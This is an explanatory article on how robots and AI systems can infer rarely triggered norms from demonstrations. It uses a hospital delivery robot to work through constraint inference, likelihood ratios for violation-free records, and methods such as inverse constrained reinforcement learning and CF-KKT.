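# Inferring rarely triggered norms from demonstrations that seldom test them

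## Norms, their triggers, and learning them from demonstrations

In machine learning and robotics, learning norms from demonstrations means inferring the rules of a place from recordings of people who already know them. Rules that apply every day can provide plenty of evidence in these recordings. Other rules apply only in rare situations, such as a fire alarm, and a recording of ordinary days may show nobody following or breaking them. The difficulty is determining what a machine should conclude from this lack of evidence and how it should act when the rare situation arises.

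Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the laboratory floor. Its engineers give it no rulebook, only recordings of 200 trips by the hospital's porters. The direct route goes through a quiet ward and takes four minutes, but on all 200 trips the porter goes around the ward, which takes six. On about one trip in a hundred, so twice in the recordings, an emergency team runs down the corridor and the porter pulls the trolley to the wall to let them pass. The hospital also has isolation signs, which are lamps over certain doors that nurses switch on when a patient inside has a dangerous infection. Porters must not go through a door while its lamp is lit. Their usual route passes through one of these doors, but the lamp happens to be off on all 200 trips.

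The example is invented, but hospitals do use such machines. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* describes a field study of a hospital delivery robot. The study pointed to a need for suitable "social behaviors" in robots that move around freely and talk. The emergency team also has a real counterpart in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), which describes an intensive care unit where staff suddenly rush to one patient's bed after the robot's planner has already predicted their movements.

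### Norms and triggers

A norm is a rule about what people may, must or must not do, which the people in a setting follow and expect others to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that norms need not be written down, and that they cover how close to stand to someone in conversation as well as theft and promises. The expectation matters as much as the habit. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, note that many people put milk in their coffee without demanding it of each other, so this is a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people do expect it of each other. Similarly, if the porters went round the quiet ward on all 200 trips because they liked the view, that would not be enough to make the detour a norm.

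Norms also differ from physical limits, because an agent is able to break them. The robot could drive through the quiet ward but not through a locked door. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of how well AI systems pick up unfamiliar norms, an agent can always make a forbidden move, and a public penalty follows. Li, Zhang and colleagues include penalties in their definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues do not, since a community might keep a norm without ever having had to punish anyone. Malle and colleagues' looser definition is more useful for rare norms, because a norm that almost never applies gives people few chances to punish anyone.

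A norm's trigger is the situation in which the norm applies. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a context, so the trigger is part of the norm. When they asked people to state the norms for everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers applied to only one scene. This early work covered only prescriptions, and asking about one scene at a time probably raised the figure. But if most norms are nearly that specific, a learner that has watched one setting for a while has seen the triggers of only a small share of the norms people know.

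In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) define an obligation by a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that discharges it, and a time limit. In their simulated world, an agent in the cleaner role who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. The hospital's emergency norm fits the same form. The precondition is that an emergency team is in the corridor, the postcondition is that the trolley is against the wall, and the time limit is a few seconds. They define a prohibition by certain actions and the effect those actions must not have.

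A rarely triggered norm is one whose trigger seldom occurs. How often a norm is triggered has no bearing on how important it is. Of the hospital's three norms, the one about isolation signs never comes up in the recordings, but it is the one where a mistake could spread an infection.

### Acting within a limit

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone the learner assumes follows the norms. Researchers call this person the expert, which here means any ordinary porter. A state is everything about the situation that matters for the next choice, such as where the trolley is, who is in the corridor, and whether a lamp is lit.

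The usual model of an expert under norms is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in a form that, with one cost and without some refinements, comes to this:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

The expert looks for a policy, a way of choosing an action a in each state s. E is the average over everything that might happen under that policy. The reward r measures what the expert wants, the cost c measures violations of the norm, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The best policy has the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most ε.

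For the porters, let the reward be −1 for every minute and the cost be 1 whenever a trip enters the quiet ward. Without the constraint, the best policy is the four-minute route. Setting ε to zero rules out that route, so the six-minute detour becomes the best policy.

A limit of zero is a hard constraint, meaning no trip may ever enter the ward. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write a hard constraint as a condition that must hold with certainty at every step, with no averaging. A limit above zero is a soft constraint, which tolerates some offences as long as the average stays within the limit. If ε were 0.05 (ignoring γ), a porter could cut through the ward on one trip in twenty, and porters who used the whole allowance would have done so about ten times in the recordings.

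"Soft" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) attach a penalty to each offence and let the agent weigh it against everything else. Their opening example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, a porter carrying blood to someone in surgery might go straight through the quiet ward, and the norm would still apply on other trips. They also let a constraint attach to an action, a place, or a feature of the situation. A feature is the natural way to express the isolation norm, since "do not enter under a lit lamp" applies at every door with a lit lamp.

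### Working backwards to the norm

In the CMDP, someone supplies the reward and the cost, and the computer finds the policy. Constraint inference instead starts with the reward and the demonstrations, and the learner must find the cost. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the aim as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. The main family of methods is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a policy from rewards.

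Liu and colleagues describe the basic procedure. In the hospital example, the learner first plans the best trip with no constraints, which goes through the quiet ward. No porter in the recordings ever goes there, so the learner marks the ward as off limits and plans again. This time it gets the six-minute detour, which matches what the porters do, so it stops. Every recorded door has its lamp off, so the learner can reproduce the porters' routes perfectly with either a cost function that forbids lit doors or one that ignores lamps.

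These methods rely on two assumptions. One is that the learner already knows the reward. Without that knowledge, a rule against entering a ward and a porter's preference for the longer route would explain the same trips equally well. Liu and colleagues give this ambiguity as the reason ICRL methods usually take the reward as given. Some newer work loosens the assumption. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) allows for several types of expert with different preferences. It sorts the demonstrations into groups and adds a constraint only if it makes every group's behaviour more likely, so a detour taken only by porters who like the view would not lead to a constraint.

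The other assumption is that the expert does the best the norms allow. Real porters make mistakes, so many methods assume only that they are more likely to take better routes than worse ones. Carelessness could then explain one odd detour, but probably not 200 identical ones.

### Three kinds of silence

When the recordings contain no violation of some norm, there are three quite different ways this can have come about.

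The trigger may never have occurred, as with the isolation sign. A second hospital might be identical except that its porters may walk through lit doors. If every lamp was off, its 200 recordings could look exactly like the first hospital's, and no method could tell the two hospitals apart from the recordings alone. Another thousand trips past unlit lamps would not show which rule applies, though they would allow an estimate of how rare lit lamps are on that route.

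Demonstrations also fail to test a norm when its trigger occurs but breaking the norm would gain nothing. Suppose every trip passes the door of a linen store, and no porter ever takes the trolley in. There may be a rule against it, or there may equally be no rule, since going in wouldn't shorten any trip. Liu and colleagues give the example of a small grid where an expert takes a roundabout path to a goal. Three different forbidden regions all fit the path, but only the region in the middle row explains the extra steps. Forbidding the top or bottom row makes little difference to where the expert goes. In the optimisation theory that Zhang and colleagues use, a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, which means it doesn't affect the expert's choice.

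In the remaining case, the trigger occurred and the expert followed the norm even though breaking it would have been to their advantage. In the quiet ward example, each detour takes two minutes, so the porters gave up 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours of work, over 200 trips, and that sacrifice needs an explanation. Malle and colleagues make the same point with an ice-cream stand, where everybody would rather order on arrival, so people who wait in line are probably following a norm. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea in a program that generates alternatives close to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. It treats these alternatives as likely violations, because otherwise the expert would have chosen them.

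Only this last kind of silence is strong evidence of a norm, and its strength depends on how well the learner knows the reward. If the quiet ward had a heavy door that took three minutes to open with a trolley, the detour would be the fastest route, and taking it would not sacrifice seven hours.

The emergency team also belongs here, though only just. Pulling over delays the porter, who would have gained by carrying on. But there are only two such trips, and perhaps both porters did not want six people running into them. No team came on the other 198 trips, so those trips provide no evidence about what porters are obliged to do when one does. The emergency norm is at least an obligation, so compliance with it can be seen. As Malle and colleagues observe, people who comply with a prohibition typically leave no behaviour to observe, and the learner has to notice what they could have gained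 by breaking it.

People seem to manage this without much trouble. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, had American participants read about someone walking down a city street holding a crumpled piece of paper. Participants judged a norm against littering more likely if the walker held on to the paper, and less likely if the walker dropped it. If a bystander then objected to the littering, participants judged the norm more likely again.

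Current AI systems do much worse at learning from compliance. In NormGym, Li and colleagues put language models into simulated communities with arbitrary hidden norms. The models' stated beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others penalised, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held to a mistaken rule about keeping its distance from members of other groups, even though 173 unpunished moves by other agents contradicted it. It changed course only when it was penalised itself. The model had more trouble inferring the norm than obeying it. It finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of tests when told the norm outright, but in only 44.0% when it had to infer the norm.

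NormGym is an easier setting than the hospital. Li and colleagues ensure that at least one other agent breaks the norm while the model is learning, and they design every test so that the shortest route breaks it too. The hospital robot has neither advantage with the isolation sign.

There are five main views about what the robot should do when it first finds the lamp lit. Under the permissive default, it assumes that whatever the demonstrations do not show to be forbidden is allowed, so it drives through the door as the porters did 200 times. Under the conservative default, it assumes that whatever they do not show to be allowed is forbidden, so it stops. A third view is that it should ask a nurse or request a demonstration for this situation. A fourth is that it should look for possible clues in how people have left the place, such as a box of gowns by the door. A fifth is that it should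 extend norms from situations it has seen, reasoning from the quiet ward to other places where patients need protection. The choice among these views depends on what the porters meant, if anything, by never showing the robot a lit lamp, and on whether a needless stop or a wrongful entry would be worse for the hospital.

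## How much a record without violations tells

The two trips on which a porter made way for an emergency team are some evidence of a norm. How much they should raise the robot's belief in that norm depends on how often porters would have carried on if there were no norm.

### The likelihood ratio

The two hypotheses are that porters have a norm of making way, and that they have no such norm and do as they please. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the recordings if the norm exists, divided by their probability if it does not.

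Let k be the number of triggers in the recordings. Let q be the chance that someone indifferent to the norm would break it at any one trigger, and e the chance that a follower would break it anyway, through carelessness for example. An indifferent porter gets through one trigger without a violation with probability 1 − q, and through k separate triggers with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For a follower the figure is (1 − e)ᵏ. So after k triggers and no violation,

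likelihood ratio = ( (1 − e) / (1 − q) )ᵏ

Under Bayes' rule, the odds on the norm after the recordings equal the odds before them multiplied by this ratio. For the isolation signs, k is zero, which makes the ratio 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Any belief about lit lamps has to come from somewhere else, such as norms in other places.

For the emergency team, suppose that followers never slip (e = 0) and that the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the norm exists, or odds of 1 to 9. If an indifferent porter would carry on 30% of the time, two triggers without a violation give a ratio of 1/0.7², or 2.04. The probability rises to about 0.18, so the norm is still much more likely not to exist. If an indifferent porter would carry on only 2% of the time for fear of a collision, the ratio is 1.04 and the probability stays near 0.10.

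The robot needs a ratio of 171 to reach a probability of 0.95 from the same start. With q at 0.3 this takes 15 triggers, or about 1,500 trips if an emergency comes up on one trip in a hundred. With q at 0.02 it takes 255 triggers, or about 25,500 trips. These trip counts are averages. There is a 0.99²⁰⁰ chance, or about 13%, that 200 trips include no emergency and the engineers learn nothing about this norm.

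The quiet-ward norm is much easier to infer because every trip triggers it. Even if an indifferent porter would cut through the ward on only 2% of trips, 200 detours give a likelihood ratio of 57 and raise the norm's probability from a prior of 0.1 to 0.86.

### Habits, slips and strong priors

The exponent k is correct only if each trigger is an independent test. Suppose one porter in five always pulls over out of habit, norm or no norm, and a single porter made all the recordings. Then even without a norm, there is a 20% chance that no violation would ever appear. However many trips that porter records, the ratio can't exceed 5, and a prior of 0.1 can't rise above 0.36. Six different porters who each met one emergency would provide slightly better evidence, if those without the habit carry on 30% of the time when there is no norm.

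Setting e to zero is also risky, because a single violation then rules the norm out completely. The basic method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) permanently removes a candidate obligation after one violation, so it is accurate only when nobody ever breaks a norm. If followers break the norm 5% of the time and q is 0.3, a violation divides the odds by six, while each act of compliance multiplies them by only 1.36. It therefore takes about six compliant porters to offset one violation.

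An extended version of the method tallies compliance and violation for each candidate norm and accepts the norm if the balance passes a threshold. Oddly, it includes an obligation only if somebody has fulfilled it at least once, but includes a prohibition whenever nobody has violated it, even if nobody had occasion to. By the likelihood ratio, there is no evidence for a prohibition that nobody had occasion to violate.

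Some norms are also hard to follow, which makes e larger than a learner might expect. In the simulated world of Oldenburg and Tan, farmers were obliged to pay their cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4, since it often inferred from the failures that no norm existed.

If the prior probability of a norm is near 1, seeing people comply can raise it only slightly. In Tan and Ong's study of littering and of returning trays in a restaurant, many participants were certain of the norm before they saw anyone act. This made it hard to detect whether compliance raised their belief, and easier to detect whether a violation lowered it. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the study in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what the norms might be.

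### Testing a robot that has already learned

Suppose the head nurse has now told the engineers that trolleys must make way, and they want to know whether the robot's learned policy does so. They send it on test trips and count violations. If the robot breaks the norm at a fraction v of triggers, it gets through k triggers without a violation with probability (1 − v)ᵏ. The usual 95% upper limit on v is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

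v = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is roughly 3/k when k is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can be 95% confident that the risk of death is at most about 3%.

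According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the approximation is meant for samples above about 30. With only two triggers, it would give an upper limit of 150%. The exact limit is 78%, so two triggers without a violation do not rule out a robot that carries on past three in four emergency teams.

The engineers should apply the rule to triggers rather than trips. Two hundred trips without a violation give a limit of 1.5% per trip, but a robot that ignored every emergency team would commit a violation on only 1% of trips, which is within that limit. It would also have a 13% chance of finishing the whole test without meeting a team. To bring the limit down to 1% of triggers, the engineers need about 300 emergencies in which the robot makes way, which would take about 30,000 ordinary trips.

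The upper limit is not a best guess at the violation rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug safety, where regulators have companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make some look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be conservative may backfire when the numbers are used in further calculations. They prefer to put existing knowledge into a prior.

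A neutral prior isn't a good way to avoid this either because, as Winkler and colleagues point out, different neutral priors can give conflicting estimates. After two emergencies without a violation, a prior that treats every violation rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of 25%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 17%. After 300 emergencies without a violation, both figures would be well under 1%, and the choice would hardly matter.

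### How people reason from absence

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, argue that inference from missing evidence is fine in form, and that its strength depends on the prior and on the sensitivity of the test, meaning the chance that the test would have detected the thing if it were there. They point out that people routinely accept such arguments, for example that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Logic textbooks have long treated the inference as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, and their stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. That argument is weak because nobody has a good test for ghosts, and because ghosts were unlikely to begin with.

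"Porters must make way, because no porter failed to" has the same form as the ghost argument, while "There is no rule about lit doors, because no porter showed one" is closer to the drug argument. Neither is a fallacy because of its form, and the strength of both depends on how sensitive the recordings are. If porters had no norm of making way and q were 0.3, two emergencies would have revealed this with a probability of 51%. If q were 0.02, the probability would be 4%. For the isolation signs it is zero, whether the argument is for a norm or against one.

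Hahn and colleagues tested how 72 undergraduates at Cardiff University judged such arguments. The arguments concerned a book in a library catalogue, a procedure in a patient's notes, a secret treaty in newspaper archives, and a stop in a train timetable. Some rested on a direct statement in the source, and others on what the source left out. The students rated arguments from omission as weaker than a direct statement that the thing existed, but did not dismiss them. Arguments of the ghost type, from "it doesn't say no" to "yes", averaged 3.36 out of 10.

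In the library case the students even preferred the ghost type. They gave an average rating of 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing, and 4.0 to the argument that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as present. Each student saw only one version of each topic, so each average is based on only about 18 ratings. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an argument's form determines its strength.

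People also seem to notice how much evidence there is. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) reports an earlier experiment in which participants responded differently to one test than to 50, as a Bayesian account predicts.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how surprising an absence is. Hsu and Chater (2009), in *Learning absence exceptions to general rules*, give the example of a weekly dinner where the men wear blue or brown ties. A man who never wears blue soon stands out if most ties are blue, but he could go unnoticed for years if blue ties are rare. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that varied how expected an absence was. People could tell coincidence from a real pattern, and their judgments fitted a simple Bayesian model. Rarely triggered norms are like the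 rare blue ties, since even a careful observer should expect long stretches in which nothing triggers them.

This reasoning depends on knowing what one would have seen, and people can be wrong about that. In *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, Schipper and Mazor (2025) had participants look for letters in flickering noise. Participants believed that larger letters were easier to spot, but they were better at detecting smaller ones. Their confidence that no letter was there followed the mistaken belief. A robot with a bad estimate of q would make the same kind of error, and recordings without violations would not correct it.

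### Unseen triggers and filtered recordings

So far the robot has been able to count the emergencies. Suppose instead that the hospital has no video, only a corridor sensor that logs a "close pass" whenever a moving trolley comes within a metre of a running team. After 200 trips the log is empty, and nobody knows whether the porters made way for two teams or ten, or never met one.

The robot then has to guess how often emergencies happen. If they happen on one trip in a hundred, with q at 0.3 and e at 0, the empty log gives a ratio of 1.82 and raises a prior of 0.1 to 0.17. At one trip in a thousand, the probability rises only to 0.11, and at one in ten it rises to 0.98. The same log can therefore leave the robot doubtful or nearly certain, depending on an emergency rate that the log does not record. A learner that treated all 200 trips as tests would be unjustifiably more confident. Recordings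 of the trolley's position alone would be worse than the sensor, because they would not distinguish a porter who carried on past a team from one in an empty corridor.

When researchers report that a trial found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough their detection methods were, and how many patients they studied and for how long. For the robot, the equivalent questions are whether the sensor would have caught a violation and how many emergencies there were.

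Oldenburg and Tan found that their learner inferred false norms about situations that never arose. For example, it inferred that moving was forbidden when more than 55% of the river was dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the agents cleaned it regularly. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A plausible explanation is that the learner treated the cleaning as evidence for the norm, since agents who had to stand still beside a dirty river would have a good reason to keep it clean. The learner considered 68 possible norms, of which five were real. By the end it had found 83% of the real ones on average, but many of the norms it accepted were false. As it observed more, the share of accepted norms that were real fell from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

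Filtering can make the absence of violations uninformative. Suppose the company that prepares the recordings deletes every trip with a close pass to keep near misses out of its training data, and would do so whether or not the hospital had a norm. The remaining trips would then contain no violations under either hypothesis, so the absence of violations has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many emergencies the recordings contain.

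The number of emergencies might still provide a little evidence. If porters had no norm, the company would have deleted some of the trips with emergencies, so fewer emergencies would appear in the remaining trips. A robot that knew the true rate was one in a hundred, and found two emergencies in its 200 filtered trips, could get a likelihood ratio of about 1.12 in favor of a norm, compared with 2.04 from unfiltered recordings. If the company reported how many trips it had deleted and why, the robot could recover much more evidence.

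Who does the filtering also matters. A supervisor who deletes only trips that broke an actual hospital rule would leave the close passes in if no rule covered them, so their absence would still favour a norm. But the robot could no longer learn e, so a norm that porters break half the time would look like one they always follow.

People take filters into account when they know about them. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) told 225 online participants about a robot collecting rocks on another planet, some of which contained a valuable substance called plaxium. All participants saw the same small rocks, which all contained plaxium. Half were told that only small rocks fitted the robot's claw, so the lack of large rocks was no evidence about whether large rocks contained plaxium. The others were told that the robot picked rocks using a camera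 that detected plaxium, so large rocks with plaxium should have turned up if there were any.

After two rocks, the groups did not clearly differ. After six, the camera group was much less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium, and the data were about 2,700 times more probable if the explanation mattered than if it didn't. Like the company's deletions, the claw keeps some cases out of sight regardless of the truth about them.

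Rarity was harder for people to take into account. In another experiment with 789 participants, Hayes and colleagues told some of them that large rocks were rare. This should have made the lack of large rocks less informative for the camera group, just as a lack of violations means less when emergencies are rare. They found no clear sign of this adjustment, either in this experiment or in three similar ones. It appeared only when they raised the imbalance from about 6:1 to about 25:1 and added a screen showing the two kinds of rock in side-by-side columns. Engineers reviewing 200 recordings without a violation may well need a similar prompt, such as a count of emergencies next to the count of trips.

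## What an expert's choices reveal about a hidden constraint

How strongly a clean record supports a norm depends on q, the chance that someone indifferent to the norm would break it. Most constraint-inference methods calculate q from the reward, assuming that an expert always takes the highest-reward action the rules allow. Under this assumption, a porter with no norm to follow would certainly take a shortcut that saved two minutes, so q is 1 and a single refusal proves that something forbids the shortcut. The same porter would never take a turning that only wasted time, so q is 0 and avoiding that turning is no evidence of a norm, however often it happens.

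### Binding and slack constraints

A constraint binds when it changes what the expert does, because breaking it would have paid. Otherwise it is slack. Suppose a porter chooses the trolley's speed v, in metres per second. With no rule the best speed would be 1.5, since a slower trolley wastes time and a faster one spills medicine. A simple reward with this shape is r(v) = −(v − 1.5)². If the hospital has a speed limit L, the porter's best speed satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints:

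r′(v) = λ,  v ≤ L,  λ ≥ 0,  λ(v − L) = 0

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the porter's reward would rise if the hospital relaxed the limit slightly. By the last condition, either the porter drives exactly at the limit or λ is zero. With a limit of 1.2, the porter drives at 1.2 and λ is 0.6. With a limit of 2, the porter drives at 1.5 and λ is zero. Limits of 1.6, 2 and 10 all produce the same recordings as no limit. Engineers who see porters driving at 1.2 can therefore work out the limit exactly, but if they see 1.5 they learn only that any limit is at least 1.5.

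Over a whole trip, the conditions apply at every step and include extra terms for how each action moves the trolley. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) shows that if a state has n dimensions and the boundary is a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the learner needs n linearly independent states at which the constraint binds. On a floor plan n is 2, so two separate points where porters' tracks touch the edge of a no-go area are enough to draw the edge. The rest of the tracks show only which side is allowed. The learner must also know how many constraints there are and which points are binding, which is a strong assumption when the constraint is hidden.

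Careful experts complicate this inference because they keep a margin. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (2025) models experts who plan to stay within the constraint even under the worst possible disturbance. A porter who plans this way might never touch the edge on any recorded trip, even though the edge shapes every trip. The learner then has to apply the KKT conditions to the expert's worst-case plan, not the recorded path.

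### Three classes of action

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sort every possible action by what the expert's behaviour implies about it. Their feasible cost set contains the cost functions that make the expert's policy optimal while forbidding no more than they need to. The sorting uses the reward advantage of an action a in a state s:

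A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected total reward from following the expert's policy from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total from taking a first and following the expert afterwards. For a hard constraint, the classes are:

| What the expert does | Reward advantage | What follows about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action | – | Zero |
| Does not take it | Above zero | Must be above zero |
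| Does not take it | Zero or below | Any cost fits; by convention, zero |

In a small example grid, each square is a stretch of floor, and a trolley takes one minute to move one square up, down, left or right.

```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

On every recorded trip, the porter goes from D to F through A, B and C, which takes four minutes. Going through E would take two. E is the only square on that shorter route that porters don't use, so if norms attach to squares, E must be forbidden. The bottom route, through G, H and I, also takes four minutes, so the porters' choice of the top route doesn't reveal whether the bottom squares are allowed. The evidence about E comes only from the choice at D. From B, reaching F takes two minutes through either C or E, so choosing C there reveals nothing about whether E is forbidden.

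The trips visit five of the nine squares, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible forbidden sets among the other four. The refusal of E rules out half of them, and the remaining eight all explain the trips perfectly. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole problem ill-posed for this reason. The convention in the last row of the table favours short explanations, so it picks the set containing only E. The case for a permissive default relies on the same preference, but no porter's behaviour supports it. Yue and colleagues note in their proof that any cost on the third class would leave the expert's policy optimal.

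The work itself is somewhat inconsistent about ties like the one between the top and bottom routes. The 2024 preprint calls an equally good route a violation if the expert avoids it, although its own lemma puts such a route in the third class. A later poster by Yue and colleagues is consistent with the lemma, stating that on such routes the constraints "may or may not be violated". If porters settled ties by tossing a coin, 200 identical choices would strongly suggest a hidden constraint, but a shared habit would explain those choices just as well.

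One trip from G to I would settle whether H is allowed, which more trips from D to F would not. A porter who takes the two-minute route straight through H shows that it is allowed, while one who takes the six-minute route round by the top row shows that it isn't. Without a task like that, even a learner that makes no mistakes can miss a real constraint. In two of the four simulated grids that Yue and colleagues tested, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some of the true ones did not affect the expert's best route.

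The same scheme works for soft constraints if the expert's policy is deterministic, with the addition that an expert who passes up a higher-reward action must already have reached the constraint's limit. Otherwise, the expert could have increased the reward by taking that action occasionally without exceeding the limit.

The scheme leaves out states in which every available action breaks the constraint, because no expert policy exists there to explain. If someone switches the robot on in the middle of the quiet ward, where every way out leads through more of the ward, the porters' policy doesn't specify which way to go.

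### Cheaper routes the expert passed up

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a general method for inferring a constraint from the better routes a demonstrator passes up. The algorithm is given the measure used to score routes, how the robot can move, and where each trip starts and ends. For each demonstration, it generates routes that would have scored better and that the robot could physically have followed. If the demonstrator took the best route the constraint allowed, all of these routes must violate the constraint somewhere.

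In a continuous space, the learner cannot list every route that scores better than the expert's, so it samples them. It starts from one such route, changes it in a random direction by a random amount, keeps the result if it is still possible and still scores better than the expert's, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells that includes none on a demonstrated route and at least one on every better-scoring route.

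Knowing that at least one cell on a route is forbidden is weak evidence when the route is long. If an expert passes up a better route through ten unfamiliar cells, that rules out only the possibility that all ten are allowed, which is one of 1,024 combinations of allowed and forbidden cells. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short pieces of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If a better route made this way has only one unfamiliar cell, that cell must be forbidden.

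They tested the idea on a grid of five by five squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. At the start, any of the 2²⁵ sets of squares, about 33.5 million, could have been the forbidden one. They counted how many remained possible after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Using only the safe routes | Also using cheaper routes refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
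| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could distinguish the last three sets, which differ only in two squares. No task on the grid has a better route that passes through just one of those squares, so the learner can establish that at least one is forbidden but not which.

Chou and colleagues proved more generally that a learner can be certain only about states within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. To prove that one state on a more efficient route is forbidden, the learner must know that all the others are allowed, so the states before and after it must both lie outside the region. A robot that moves at most a metre per step could therefore be sure only about the outermost metre of the quiet ward, never about the beds in the middle. To fill in the rest, Chou and colleagues assume that neighbouring cells are usually alike. This assumption improved their maps, but it removes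 the guarantee that every cell marked forbidden really is.

A demonstration can also provide no evidence about a constraint. If the reward depends only on distance, a porter who walks straight down a corridor is taking the shortest path, and would do so whether or not the rooms on either side were off limits.

### Learning the comparison from recordings

Chou and colleagues' learner needs an exact model of how the robot moves. Other methods avoid this by letting the learner experiment, which may mean breaking the hidden constraint to find it, or by giving it recordings in which someone may already have broken it. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid all three with Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which learns only from recordings of experts who kept to the constraint.

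The first step is to train a neural network on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The method then takes stretches of 24 consecutive expert steps and makes 64 altered copies of the actions in each stretch by adding random noise. It runs every copy through the predictive model from the same starting state, and runs the expert's real actions through the model too, so that errors in the model affect both sides of the comparison. Each version gets a score:

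J = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ²³r₂₃ + γ²⁴V(x₂₄)

The r terms are the rewards along the stretch, and V(x₂₄) is the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from the final state while obeying the constraint. Without V(x₂₄), a trolley that raced into a dead end could look like an improvement. The method keeps the altered versions that score higher than the expert's and trains a second network, which represents the constraint, to treat them as violations.

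A short lemma justifies this. If the expert's trip is the best possible one that obeys the constraint, and the model and V are exact, then any altered version that scores higher must break the constraint somewhere in its 24 steps. Suppose one scored higher without breaking it. There must be a permitted way to continue from where it ends, because otherwise V would be minus infinity. Joining that continuation to the altered stretch would make a complete trip that obeys the constraint and earns more than the expert's, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's trip is best.

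In practice the model and V are estimates, with V learned from the rewards the experts went on to receive. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the selected versions against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks, and found that between 92% and 100% contained at least one real violation. Long stretches were necessary. In a task where a running robot must not go back past a certain point, none of the selected versions broke the constraint on the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

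The method also applies the KKT conditions to the expert's steps. The learned constraint must allow every recorded step and account for places where the expert could apparently have gained by acting a little differently. Applying the conditions to whole trips made training numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues apply them one step at a time and ignore how the steps constrain each other.

They first tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden regions. To measure accuracy, they divided the area that was both forbidden and marked as forbidden by the area that was either. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from stored data but needs some that may contain violations. Both methods marked the same share of each maze, 15%, so CF-KKT's advantage came from marking better places and not from marking more of them. A planner then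 used the learned maps to steer to a goal, and Zhang and colleagues recorded how much of the time it spent in forbidden territory:

| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

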